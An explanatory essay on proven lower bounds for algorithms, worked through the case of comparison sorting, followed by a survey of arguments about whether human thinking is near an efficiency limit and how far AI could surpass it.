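# Limits on the efficiency of algorithms, and how near human thinking is to them

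## What a lower limit on an algorithm's cost is: the case of sorting

An algorithm is a fixed list of unambiguous steps that solves a clearly stated problem. Long division is one, and so is the routine that puts a phone's contacts in alphabetical order. Two algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in how much work they take, and much of computer science consists of finding ones that take less. For some problems, mathematicians have also proved a lower limit on this work, meaning that no algorithm of a given kind can solve the problem with less.

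Human thinking also uses time and energy to turn information into answers, and people have asked whether there is a similar lower limit on how much it needs. Some writers believe there is and that humans are already close to it, so a better-designed mind would think only slightly better than a good human one. Others believe humans are far from the limit, and still others doubt that one limit could apply to anything as varied as thinking. The answer bears on how far artificial intelligence could surpass human ability, and how much of that improvement could come from better software alone. Sorting a list is the usual example of a task with a known limit, and the example is small enough for a reader to check every number in it.

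### Cost, growth and bounds

The *cost* of an algorithm is the amount of some resource it uses: steps, memory, energy or data. If no resource is named, cost means steps. In comparison sorting, an algorithm must put n items in order, and it can learn about the order only by comparing two items at a time to see which comes first. Each comparison counts as one step. One crude method compares every pair of items and ranks each item by how many others come before it. This takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten items and 190 for twenty, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

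*Order of growth* describes how the number of operations rises with n once n is large. It leaves out the smaller terms and the *constant factor*, the fixed number that multiplies the largest term. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of a method that takes 0.5(n² + n) operations to alphabetise n file names. Its order of growth is n², written O(n²), and the 2 is its *exponent*. The constant factor still affects how long an algorithm takes to run. Bubble sort passes over a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order, while insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Both are O(n²), but *Bubble Sort* (Astrachan, 2003) reports that bubble sort took nearly three times as long as insertion sort in a test on strings in Java.

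The amount of work a sorting algorithm does depends on the order of the list as well as its length. The *worst case* is the input of a given size that makes an algorithm do the most work. Quicksort picks one item, splits the rest into those that come before it and those that come after, and then does the same to each part. A version that always picks the first item has its worst case when the list is already in order, because each split removes only one item and the algorithm ends up comparing every pair.

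An *upper bound* on a problem is a number of steps within which some known algorithm solves it. The crude method of comparing all pairs, for example, gives sorting an upper bound of O(n²). A *lower bound* is a proven minimum for every algorithm of a stated kind. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) starts with an easy one: sorting n numbers takes at least n steps, because every number has to go into its place. Researchers narrow the gap between the two bounds by inventing faster algorithms or proving higher lower bounds. When the bounds meet, the algorithm is *optimal*, which normally means optimal up to a constant factor. Proving a lower bound tends to be harder than finding an algorithm, since the proof has to cover every algorithm of the stated kind, including those nobody has thought of yet.

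For many problems, nobody has proved a lower bound close to the running time of the best known algorithm, so computer scientists rely on weaker evidence. Some of it concerns the difference between polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of n such as n³, and exponential time, which multiplies with every item added. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A well-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. Sherry and Thompson use it to illustrate exponential time, which often makes even n = 100 impractical on a modern computer. Showing that a problem is NP-hard establishes that it is at least as hard as every problem in this very large family, but doesn't prove a lower bound on its running time.

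A *conditional lower bound* is a lower limit whose proof assumes an unproved hypothesis. One example concerns edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. In Liu's example, HUMPTY becomes DUMPTY in one change. An O(n²) algorithm for computing edit distance dates from 1968. In 2015 two teams independently proved that no algorithm can reduce the exponent below 2 if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is, roughly, that no method solves a certain kind of logic puzzle much faster than trying every possible answer. If somebody refuted it, the proof would no longer establish the edit-distance bound, although the bound might still be true.

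### Why comparison sorting has a floor

The lower bound for comparison sorting can be proved in a few lines, without relying on any unproven hypothesis. A list of n different items can be in any of n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Three items have 6 possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800. To sort a list, an algorithm has to determine which order it is in.

Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so it divides the orders that are still possible into two groups. Whatever pair the algorithm picks, one of the groups contains at least half of them, and in the worst case the true order lies in that larger group. One comparison therefore leaves at least n!/2 orders in play, two leave at least n!/4, and k comparisons leave at least n!/2ᵏ. The algorithm cannot stop until a single order remains. So 2ᵏ must be at least as large as n!, which is another way of writing

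k ≥ log₂(n!).

For three items log₂ 6 is about 2.58, so two comparisons cannot always be enough, and three are.

The bound, log₂(n!), is the sum of log₂ 1, log₂ 2 and so on up to log₂ n. Most of these n terms are nearly as large as the last one, and Stirling's approximation, a formula for large factorials, shows that they fall short of it by about 1.44 on average. The bound is therefore close to n log₂ n − 1.4427n. *Near-Optimal In-Place Sorting* (Xu and Chick, 2026) points out that the same bound holds for the average over all possible orders, so being fast on some easy lists does not help much.

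The reasoning comes from information theory, in which the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit. At least two people applied it to sorting in 1956. Gleason derived the bound in a confidential IBM memo, *Some Comments on the Problem of Sorting* (1956). Howard Demuth used the same tools in a Stanford thesis and published the work almost three decades later as *Electronic Data Sorting* (1985).

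### A list of a million items

Merge sort comes very close to this lower limit. It starts by treating each item as an ordered list of length one, then merges lists in pairs to make ordered lists of two, then four, then eight, until only one list is left. Merging takes few comparisons because the next item of the combined list is always at the front of one of the two lists, so one comparison finds it. Merging lists of a and b items takes at most a + b − 1 comparisons. For eight items, the three rounds take at most 4, 6 and 7 comparisons, or 17 in all. The lower limit is 16, and comparing every pair would take 28.

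With a million items the difference is of another kind altogether.

| Items | Comparing every pair | Merge sort, at most | Lower bound | Merge sort is cheaper by a factor of | Most that any later method could save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,977 | 8,530 | 56 | 5.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 499,999,500,000 | 18,951,425 | 18,488,885 | 26,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500 million billion | 28.93 billion | 28.45 billion | 17 million | 1.6% |

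A machine that made a billion comparisons a second would take more than eight minutes to compare every pair in the million-item list. Merge sort would take about 19 milliseconds. No algorithm could save even half a millisecond more by making fewer comparisons in the worst case.

Part of the remaining gap cannot be closed, because the bound is not always attainable. Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published a method in 1959 that matches the bound for lists of up to 11 items. For 12 items the bound is 29 comparisons, but an exhaustive computer search in the 1960s showed that the minimum is 30. Stober and Weiß filled the last gaps in the exact answers for up to 22 items, also by computer search, in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022). They found that 16 items need 46 comparisons. Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote the standard work on sorting, had conjectured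 45. For long lists the exact minimum is unknown. The average number of comparisons can come very close to the lower bound. *On the Average Case of MergeInsertion* (2019) cites a method that averages about n log₂ n − 1.4106n comparisons, which is within 0.2% of the bound for a million items.

### What the bound leaves out

Gleason concluded that his own measure, the number of comparisons, was not an appropriate measure of efficiency. He divided the work of a sorting program into "decisive" steps, where the data affect what happens next, and "administrative" ones, such as moving items and keeping count. Information theory sets a lower limit only on the number of decisive steps. His best example is a form of insertion that compares each new item with the middle one of those already in order, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs to, and so on until its place is clear. For a million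 items, this averages only about 0.3% more comparisons than the minimum. But every insertion into an ordinary stored list moves all the later items along by one place, which adds up to about 250 billion moves. This made the method hopeless on the magnetic tapes of 1956.

He also showed that a counting argument can give a lower limit far below the true minimum. Suppose a file of a million cards is in order, with exactly one card duplicated, and the task is to find the matching pair. The pair can be in 999,999 places, so the counting argument gives a lower limit of about 20 yes-or-no questions. Twenty would be enough if each question could halve the part of the file left to search, but comparing two cards doesn't show which half contains the pair. The search has to compare neighbours one after another, which takes about half a million comparisons on average, so the lower limit is correct but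 nearly useless. Sorting is a fortunate case because comparing two items, which a program can do quickly, is almost as informative as the best possible yes-or-no question.

The best method also depends on the machine. Demuth's thesis proved that bubble sort is, in a certain sense, the optimal way to sort on one peculiar type of machine. Knuth, whom Astrachan quotes, admired the mathematics but added that the other methods in the thesis were always better in practice. A lower bound therefore applies only to a particular kind of algorithm and a particular measure of efficiency. The bound for comparison sorting does not apply to methods that avoid comparisons, such as sorting numbers digit by digit.

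### The near-optimal method came early

Merge sort, which takes about n log n steps, dates from the first years of computing, so sorting did not improve gradually from n² methods to n log n. Histories usually place its origin in 1945, when John von Neumann, a mathematician helping to design one of the first stored-program computers, wrote out a program for it by hand. Knuth (2021), in *von Neumann's manuscript (spring 1945)*, describes 23 handwritten pages. Knuth (1970), in *Von Neumann's First Computer Program*, judged this to be probably the oldest surviving program for a stored-program computer. Von Neumann had designed the machine's instructions mainly for arithmetic and wanted to know whether they could also control a complicated logical process. Sorting was a good test, partly because IBM already sold machines that sorted punched cards, which gave him a speed to beat.

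The 1945 pages cover only the merging step, which von Neumann called meshing. He meant a more general sorting program to call it, as *The 1945 Meshing Routine* explains. He and Herman Goldstine published the full method in *Planning and Coding of Problems for an Electronic Computing Instrument* (1948). They worked out that the running time is proportional to n multiplied by the number of rounds of merging, which they put at 8 for a hundred items, 10 for a thousand and 14 for ten thousand. The running time therefore grows as n log n. Eight years later, Gleason proved in a memo that no lower order of growth was possible.

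Bubble sort appears in the written record later than merging. Astrachan found a reference to a version studied on a US Army computer in 1955, a 1956 analysis that called it "sorting by exchange", and no printed use of "bubble sort" before 1962. The n² methods themselves must be far older, since anyone who arranges a hand of cards is doing insertion sort. On computers, however, an almost optimal method was available from the beginning, and the worse ones stayed in use alongside it. Sherry and Thompson count 18 comparison sorting algorithms, including merge sort and bubble sort, and these are plainly not a series of steady improvements.

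Quicksort doesn't fit a pattern of steadily falling comparison counts either. Tony Hoare published it in 1961, well after merge sort, yet it makes more comparisons. Sorting a million items in random order takes it about 24.8 million comparisons on average, nearly a third more than merge sort needs at its worst. In its worst case, the basic version of quicksort is still quadratic and takes 500 billion. Programmers adopted it widely anyway because it needs little memory beyond the list itself and runs fast on real machines. Heapsort, which followed in 1964, is O(n log n) even in the worst case and needs almost no extra memory, but in practice it is usually somewhat slower than a good quicksort.

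Some later methods use fewer comparisons by taking advantage of existing order, since real lists are seldom in random order. Timsort, which Tim Peters wrote for the Python language in 2002, looks for stretches that are already in order and merges them, so it needs only n − 1 comparisons for a fully sorted list. *Straightforward Entropy-Sensitive Mergesort* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for its own merge sort. Merging takes at most r log₂(n/r) + 2r − 1 comparisons for each ordered stretch of length r, and the whole list needs at most n − 1 further checks. If a million items arrive as four ordered stretches of 250,000, the total is at most about five million comparisons, far below the 18.5 million in the table. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because its proof assumed that all n! orders were possible. Four ordered stretches can interleave in at most 4ⁿ ways, so for them the same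 proof gives a lower bound of no more than log₂(4ⁿ) = 2n, or two million comparisons.

Much of the other work on sorting concerns memory use and data movement. Xu and Chick study sorting *in place*, which uses only the list's own storage and a handful of extra memory cells. The best earlier in-place method that kept the number of moves proportional to n used n log₂ n comparisons plus an excess that grew like n log₂ log₂ n. Their randomised version keeps the leading term, n log₂ n, but cuts the excess to a fixed multiple of n, except with a vanishingly small probability, and still makes only O(n) moves. This settled an open question in July 2026, some eighty years after von Neumann's manuscript.

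### Two meanings of "asymptotic"

The word "asymptotic", often used in discussions of limits on thinking, has two senses that are easily confused. In computer science it concerns the size of the input. Merge sort is asymptotically optimal, as it was in 1948, because the number of comparisons it makes stays within a constant factor of the lower bound as lists get longer. Down the rows of the table, the share of comparisons left to save falls from 5.0% to 1.6%, although the algorithm stays the same.

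When people talk about progress, they use "limit" in a second sense, for something that successive discoveries approach over years of research, each gaining less than the one before. Someone who argues that thinking must be near a limit because improvements to it are getting smaller is using this sense. Sorting supports that argument less than one might expect. Its history has one very large improvement, from the crude methods to merge sort, followed by decades of work on other things. We know that sorting is close to its limit because the lower bound has been proved, and the size of the latest gains would not have been enough to show it.

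For some problems, the best known method did improve in several steps. Liu follows the problem of finding the order for multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest multiplications. In a small example with three matrices, one order takes 432 multiplications and the other 280. Trying every order takes exponential time. A method from 1973 reduced this to O(n³), another from the early 1980s reduced it to O(n log n), and a matching lower bound in 1991 settled the question. Even this history looks more like a few separate jumps than a gradual levelling off, and someone in 1980 could not have told from the earlier improvements how many were left.

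An asymptotically optimal algorithm can still leave room for large improvements, because order of growth ignores constant factors. A sorting method that took 100 n log₂ n comparisons would count as asymptotically optimal, as merge sort does, even though it would make about a hundred times as many comparisons.

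## The view that human thinking is already near the limit

The argument that people are close to the limit can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every process that turns information into answers has a lowest possible cost.
2. The largest improvements come first, and later ones bring less and less.
3. People, or AI systems about as capable as people, are already close to the lowest cost.
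4. Further improvements will therefore be small.

It is easy to accept that a task has a minimum number of steps. Comparison sorting has a proven minimum, and any other task that takes a whole number of steps must have one too, since the count cannot go below zero. That minimum could still be far below anything anyone has achieved. Sorting gives weaker support to the idea that the largest gains come first, since its history has one huge gain and no long run of shrinking ones. It gives no support to the premise about people, because the minimum for sorting comes from counting the possible orders, and nobody has made a comparable count for thinking.

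### A ceiling near a very able person

Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, makes nearly the whole argument for this view. He posted it on 31 May on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, and said he had a doctorate in computational neuroscience but little experience of AI safety. He argued against the idea that an AI as capable as its designers would improve itself repeatedly, so that its capability grew exponentially. Bacteria in a dish also multiply exponentially, he wrote, until they reach the edge. Growth usually follows an S-shaped curve that flattens as resources run out, and he expected AI's curve to flatten within a factor of ten of the human level of knowledge.

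OpenAI reported in 2020 that the computing needed to train a model was falling exponentially. Hartmann saw no levelling off so far, but he expected one. Most early machine-learning researchers were not professional software engineers, he argued, so they had probably missed easy improvements, and once those were made, progress would slow as it had in sorting. By his account, the big gain in sorting came between bubble sort (1956) and quicksort (1959), and later methods such as Timsort were only slightly better. This account leaves out merge sort, which came before quicksort and makes fewer comparisons.

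Most of the post concerns limits outside the algorithm. Hartmann thought that Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, was ending and that training data would run out. He guessed that developers were already using about 10% of the text on the internet and in books, which left room for only one more tenfold increase. He assumed that each further improvement takes several times as much data as the one before. He thought that recording everybody's daily life would add little because books already condense what people have learned.

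An AI might try to get past this by producing new knowledge itself. Hartmann accepted that it could generate good hypotheses, but these would need testing in the real world, and experiments take time. Simulation works for chess and Go because the simulated game is the real game. A simulation of the wider world contains only the assumptions that people put into it. Many copies of an AI could pool what they learned, though each would still have to wait for its own measurements. Finally, he argued that even a mind a thousand times smarter could not predict complex systems far ahead. His example was the weather, which he said nobody can predict more than three days in advance. Forecasts are in fact useful further ahead than that, so he put this limit too low.

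Hartmann concluded that AI would probably top out at the level of a very intelligent person who knew everything humans know. Nobody has ever known more than a small fraction of that, so even this ceiling is well above any living person. The five limits also don't imply this ceiling. When a commenter objected to the title, Hartmann admitted that it was "a bit of a clickbait title" and replied that a single constraint is enough to stop exponential growth. That is true, but the constraint could stop growth at any level.

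In the same comments, under *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, he gave an example of a limit that more computing cannot overcome. He said that unlimited computing applied to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, would produce a model hardly better than the best existing one. This limit is easy to identify because the best programs already read nearly all the digits correctly. Developers have no such score for judging when a model has learned everything it could from a library of books.

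Another commenter pointed out that AI systems learn from data far less efficiently than people do, which suggests that better algorithms remain to be found. Hartmann replied that while writing the algorithm argument, he had felt it was the weakest of his five. He still doubted that much was left to find, since researchers had worked for forty years on convolutional networks, a design used mainly for images, and slow hardware had given them a strong reason to make them efficient. But he added that the brain runs on 12 watts, so "somewhere there must be huge efficiency gains". This concession is about the gap between AI and the brain, and leaves open how much better than a brain anything could be.

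### Chollet's ratio and its upper bound

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, argued in a series of tweets in March 2026 that intelligence has an upper limit. His central claim, which Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, was that "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He objected to treating intelligence as a number that can rise for ever, like height, so that a future machine might have an IQ of 10,000. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly spherical, any further improvement is marginal.

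The ratio comes from a formal definition that Chollet published in 2019. It treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner gains new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. For one task and one course of training, the learner's score is

w × s × G / (P + E).

Here s is the skill level the learner has to reach and w is the value placed on reaching it. The other three quantities are measured against the information in the shortest program that can do the task at that level. P, for prior knowledge, is the share of that information the learner has before training. E, for experience, is the relative amount of relevant new information it receives during training. G, the difficulty of generalising, is the share the learner could not get from its starting knowledge together with the simplest program that does perfectly in training. G is high when the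 situations the learner will face differ a lot from the ones it practised on. Chollet averages the score over possible courses of training, weighted by how likely each is, and then over a chosen range of tasks.

A small example shows where a bound could come from. Suppose the shortest adequate program contains 1,000 bits and two learners each start with 600 of them, so P is 0.6. One learner absorbs the other 400 bits the first time it meets them, so its E is 0.4. The other keeps only half of what it meets, so it has to meet 800 bits and its E is 0.8. If G is 0.35 for both, G / (P + E) is 0.35 for the efficient learner and 0.25 for the wasteful one. No learner with the same start and the same G could beat 0.35. Lucky guesses aside, a learner that ends up with the program must have either started with each bit or met it later, so P and E cannot add up to much less than 1.

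The bound therefore applies to how much data a learner needs, not to how many steps it takes or how much energy it uses. In 2019 Chollet listed computation, time and energy as separate kinds of efficiency that one could also measure.

It is much harder to say how close people are to the bound. No general method can compute the length of the shortest program for a task, and Chollet wrote that fully quantifying a learner's prior knowledge would generally be impractical. He also wrote in 2019 that we had no reason to assume in advance that human efficiency is an upper bound, and that people might build systems that generalise better. In 2026 he conceded that smart individuals were not quite at the bound, which implies that they are near it. He may be right, but this is his judgement and does not follow from the formula.

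Towell rejects many of Chollet's conclusions but agrees that people are close to the best possible at learning from little data. He cites people's score of about 85% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to measure this ability. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a rule, which the test-taker must work out and apply to a new case. The score is impressive, but it doesn't show how many examples a perfect learner would have needed, and adults bring decades of other experience to the test.

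Chollet conceded that machines will have large advantages besides intelligence in his sense. They can process information faster, have unlimited working memory and recall information perfectly. He thought people could get most of these benefits from external tools. A notebook or a database at least partly makes up for a poor memory, but it doesn't make its owner think faster. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person but ran a thousand times as fast would do almost three years' thinking in a day. Machines could therefore far outperform people even if Chollet is right about the ratio.

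### Diminishing returns to research

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than the average person. Economists have collected a good deal of evidence that later gains take more effort than earlier ones, and he applies it to AI. His argument concerns how fast improvements can continue, and he doesn't claim that people are near a limit. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer.

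His main figures come from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors, meaning the progress made per unit of research, fell by a factor of eighteen. Moore's law held because the industry put vastly more labour and money into research. Thorstad also cites figures for drugs and agriculture. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

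These figures are good evidence that progress takes more and more research effort, but the chip industry's record also shows how much progress can still follow. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years. To keep up that pace while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort had to grow by about 7% a year. Research productivity was already falling by 1990, yet chips were still far from their limit, since the number of transistors on a chip rose a further four-thousandfold by 2014.

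Thorstad also argues that growth in computing power overstates growth in ability. He reports that Neil Thompson and colleagues found only linear gains in performance from exponential growth in computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. How much this proves depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

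Thorstad comes closest to claiming that there is a limit when he discusses bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. He notes that computer scientists have worked on search and neural networks for a long time, and that if these are already near the best achievable performance, little room for improvement remains. His argument depends mostly on that condition, and we can't infer from long effort alone how much room is left.

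The usual reply to diminishing returns is that research effort can grow too. *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a response to an earlier essay by Chollet, argues that a simulated population of even average people would speed up discovery if it were larger than ours and ran faster. It adds that science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress, as when quantum physics helps engineers build computers that then help physicists. Thorstad accepts that research slows down partly because there is so much existing knowledge to master, and that AIs doing research would find this easier than people do. But he argues that the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them, and that even a slow decline in productivity becomes severe over many rounds of improvement.

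Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on whether research effort or difficulty grows faster. Suppose each doubling of an AI's ability makes the next doubling three times as hard. If the improved AI supplies four times as much research effort, the next doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. If it supplies only twice as much, the next doubling takes one and a half times as long. Thorstad acknowledges that several models used to argue for explosive growth already include diminishing returns, so pointing out that ideas get harder to find doesn't refute them.

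### The distance that shrinking gains leave open

Gains can shrink steadily toward a definite limit and still leave either a little or a lot of improvement to come. If each gain is half the size of the one before, all future gains together will equal the latest one. If each gain is 99% of the one before, the total still approaches a limit, but future gains will add up to 99 times the latest. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink, but their total grows without limit. With a short and irregular record, these cases would be hard to tell apart.

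The same gap appears in the discussion under Hartmann's post, where the commenter Thomas Larsen agreed that growth in AI would follow an S-shaped curve but expected it to level off far above the human level. Neither man had derived the curve's height from its shape, so they could agree on the shape and still disagree on the height. Placing people on the curve takes separate evidence about the resources human thinking uses and the minimum it would need. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and the brain, looks for that evidence in the physics of the brain's energy use, and the technologist Ramez Naam looks for it in the difficulty of the problems that any mind would have to solve.

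## The view that human thinking is far from the limit

Writers who think people are far from the limit have no proven minimum for thinking either, so they argue from indirect evidence. Most of their case is in two works. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is a long report by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Superintelligence* (2014) is a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

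Some of their arguments concern better algorithms, while others concern only faster computers or more copies of a program. Extra speed and copies are not evidence of how close an algorithm is to the lowest possible number of steps.

### A species barely able to start a civilisation

The threshold argument is that a species that slowly becomes more intelligent should start a civilisation soon after it becomes able to, when its members have roughly the lowest intelligence that a civilisation requires. Its brain would have little time to improve further, because natural selection needs many generations to change a brain noticeably, while a society with farming and writing can transform itself in a few thousand years. Bostrom wrote that people are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization".

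Evolution is slow by comparison, as a formula that Yudkowsky quotes for another purpose shows. A mutation that raises the average number of offspring by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. For an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, that is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. Farming is only about 10,000 years old, so even a very useful mutation that arose among the first farmers would probably not have reached everybody yet.

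So far the argument shows only that people are near the minimum intelligence that allows civilisation. Concluding that they are far from the maximum requires another premise. The blog Technically Exists (2018) supplies one, which is that this minimum is unlikely to also be the most intelligence that the laws of physics allow. That seems reasonable, since nothing we know of links the two levels. But the premise doesn't establish how far apart they are, so people could be a factor of two below the maximum or a factor of a million. It also doesn't establish whether a more intelligent species would have a better algorithm or just a bigger brain.

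*How minimal is our intelligence?* credits the threshold argument to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern and disputes that intelligence decided when civilisation began. Its main example is Ur, in what is now southern Iraq, which grew from a trading village in about 4000 BCE into the centre of a city-state a thousand years later. A city needs grain that will keep through bad years. Farmers in the region had an unusually wide choice of grains, and by 6000 BCE they could store 80 tons of wheat for four years or more. None of this was possible until the climate settled after the last glacial period, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

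Nobody built cities during an earlier warm spell, from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago. The post attributes this to diet. People at the time depended on fish from African lakes and rivers for a fatty acid that the growing brain needs, and only a genetic change about 80,000 years ago let them make it from other foods and move to drier places. If that is right, human brains may have been good enough for civilisation long before the first city. People would then be somewhat above the minimum needed for it, though probably not far above, since 100,000 years is only about 2% of the roughly five million years over which our ancestors' brains grew.

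### What the growth of the brain shows

If thinking were approaching a limit during human evolution, each improvement should have taken natural selection longer than the last. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this. By his round figures, the change from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ancestor that walked upright, to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the change from *Homo erectus* to modern people took only 1.8 million. He admits that three hand-picked fossils prove little, but he thinks the record of tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes also suggests steady or slightly accelerating progress.

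Yudkowsky finds a second clue in the brain's energy use. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going elsewhere, perhaps to the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, much as people with more efficient lamps can light so many more rooms that they spend more on lighting than before. He infers that, while the brain was growing, extra thinking was still useful enough to justify the energy it required.

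He draws only limited conclusions from the fourfold difference in brain size. He argues that most of the difference between people and chimpanzees probably lies in how their brains work, because natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced people much sooner if size were all it took. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, so there was probably no strong selection for size in recent times. Among people today, brain size correlates at about 0.3 with IQ, and childhood nutrition could account for part of that. Some people have brains 25% larger than average, and they aren't superhuman. He mainly concludes that our ancestors became much more intelligent without needing brains a hundred times as large.

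Stronger selection could have hidden the diminishing returns. As our ancestors came to compete more through intelligence, selection for it may have grown stronger, which kept the brain evolving at the same pace even as improvements became harder to find. Yudkowsky replies with the formula for how mutations spread. If the typical advantage had fallen from 3% to 0.3%, a helpful mutation's chance of spreading would have fallen from 6% to 0.6%, and it would have taken ten times as long to spread, so the evolution of the brain would almost have stopped.

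This is a good reply about numbers of offspring, but having more offspring isn't the same as thinking better. If people preferred the cleverest partner available, someone who was only slightly cleverer could have had many more children, and Yudkowsky concedes that this would make the gains in thinking look larger than they were. The record also ends with present-day humans, so steady progress up to now is compatible with a limit just above human thinking, though he knows of no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply at that point.

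*How Smart Are Humans?* questions how large the gains were. It suggests that people may be only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates and owe the rest of their success to language, which lets knowledge build up over generations. On this view, a species can gain language only once, so better thinking would not give AI another jump of that size. Yudkowsky, who had considered a similar objection earlier, accepted that language was a threshold but doubted that so young a species was already 99% of the way across it, when it might be 10% or 0.03%. A commenter under *How Smart Are Humans?* added that speech is a poor way to pass on knowledge, since it is notoriously hard to train a student to match an exceptional teacher but easy to copy a program. If language explains most of our success, then machines could go much further by sharing knowledge better, even if the human algorithm were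 already close to optimal.

Yudkowsky's argument about how natural selection searches for designs does concern algorithms. Selection keeps a change only if it helps immediately, so it seldom reaches designs that are useless when half finished. For instance, freely rotating wheels are very efficient, but they have evolved only a handful of times. An engineer can imagine a complete wheel and then build it. There may be better ways of thinking that evolution could not reach, although the analogy doesn't identify any.

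### The limits of a biological brain

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints ten advantages that Bostrom expected digital minds to have over people. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million. The skull and the food supply limit the number of neurons, which is a little under 100 billion. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only four or five items. A program can start with everything an earlier copy learned, while each child has to learn from the beginning.

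Slow neurons mainly limit a brain's speed, but they also restrict which algorithms it can use. A brain can perform only about a hundred steps in a row each second. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once, which works well for recognising a face but badly for a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before. A brain may therefore be unable to use the method with the fewest steps if those steps have to be done one after another.

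One cycle of a processor does much less than one firing of a neuron, so comparing their raw speeds exaggerates the machine's advantage. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, allows for this by generously assuming that a machine needs a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one nerve impulse. It concludes that the machine could still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The estimate covers only how fast a suitable machine could run. Someone would still have to work out what it should compute and supply enough transistors to do all the work in parallel. The supplement counts better-quality thinking as a separate gain.

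According to an article in the review Inference, babies' heads reach the size limit of the birth canal, so people have to be born while their brains are still quite undeveloped. Yudkowsky is less sure that the canal stopped the brain growing, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived childbirth. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the journalist Douglas Fox considers what would happen if evolution solved the problem of birth. Part of his answer, according to a forum summary, is that a larger brain needs more energy and has longer connections. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but they also push the neurons further apart, which cancels the gain.

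Fox suspected that brains made of neurons may not be able to get much more intelligent than ours. This supports the view that human brains are near a limit, but a computer doesn't have to use neurons, and childbirth doesn't restrict its size. People could therefore be close to the best that biology can do but far from the best that physics allows.

A 1999 chess game illustrates how people are limited by being unable to copy skill to one another. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people took part, coordinated by four young chess stars, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than any member could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky points out that the strongest players could not copy their skill to the others. He later added that Kasparov had been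 reading the team's discussions, which makes the result weaker evidence. In any case, copying would have strengthened the team but would not have given anyone a better algorithm than its best player already had.

Limited working memory can also make an algorithm look worse than it is. Yudkowsky considers people badly designed because most of them cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Yet the same people can do it with pencil and paper, using nine single-digit multiplications and some addition. They already have a usable algorithm but lack the working memory to hold the intermediate results.

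### Differences between people

Yudkowsky uses John von Neumann, who had a reputation as the cleverest person of his time, to show how much more a brain of ordinary size can do. Von Neumann's brain was not much larger than average, if at all, and its neurons were as slow as anyone else's, yet he produced far more than twice as much science as an average person. The difference must have come from how his brain was organised or what it had learned, which is much closer to a difference in algorithm than to one in size or speed.

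However, small differences in ability can produce large differences in scientific output. Suppose a discovery takes eight steps, and one scientist has an 80% chance of getting each step right while another has a 60% chance. The first will complete about 17% of the discoveries she attempts and the second about 1.7%, a tenfold difference. Luck, education and the choice of problem matter too, and most of the credit goes to whoever finishes first. We therefore can't tell from von Neumann's achievements how much better his thinking was. It also follows that a small improvement in thinking could greatly increase scientific output, even close to a limit.

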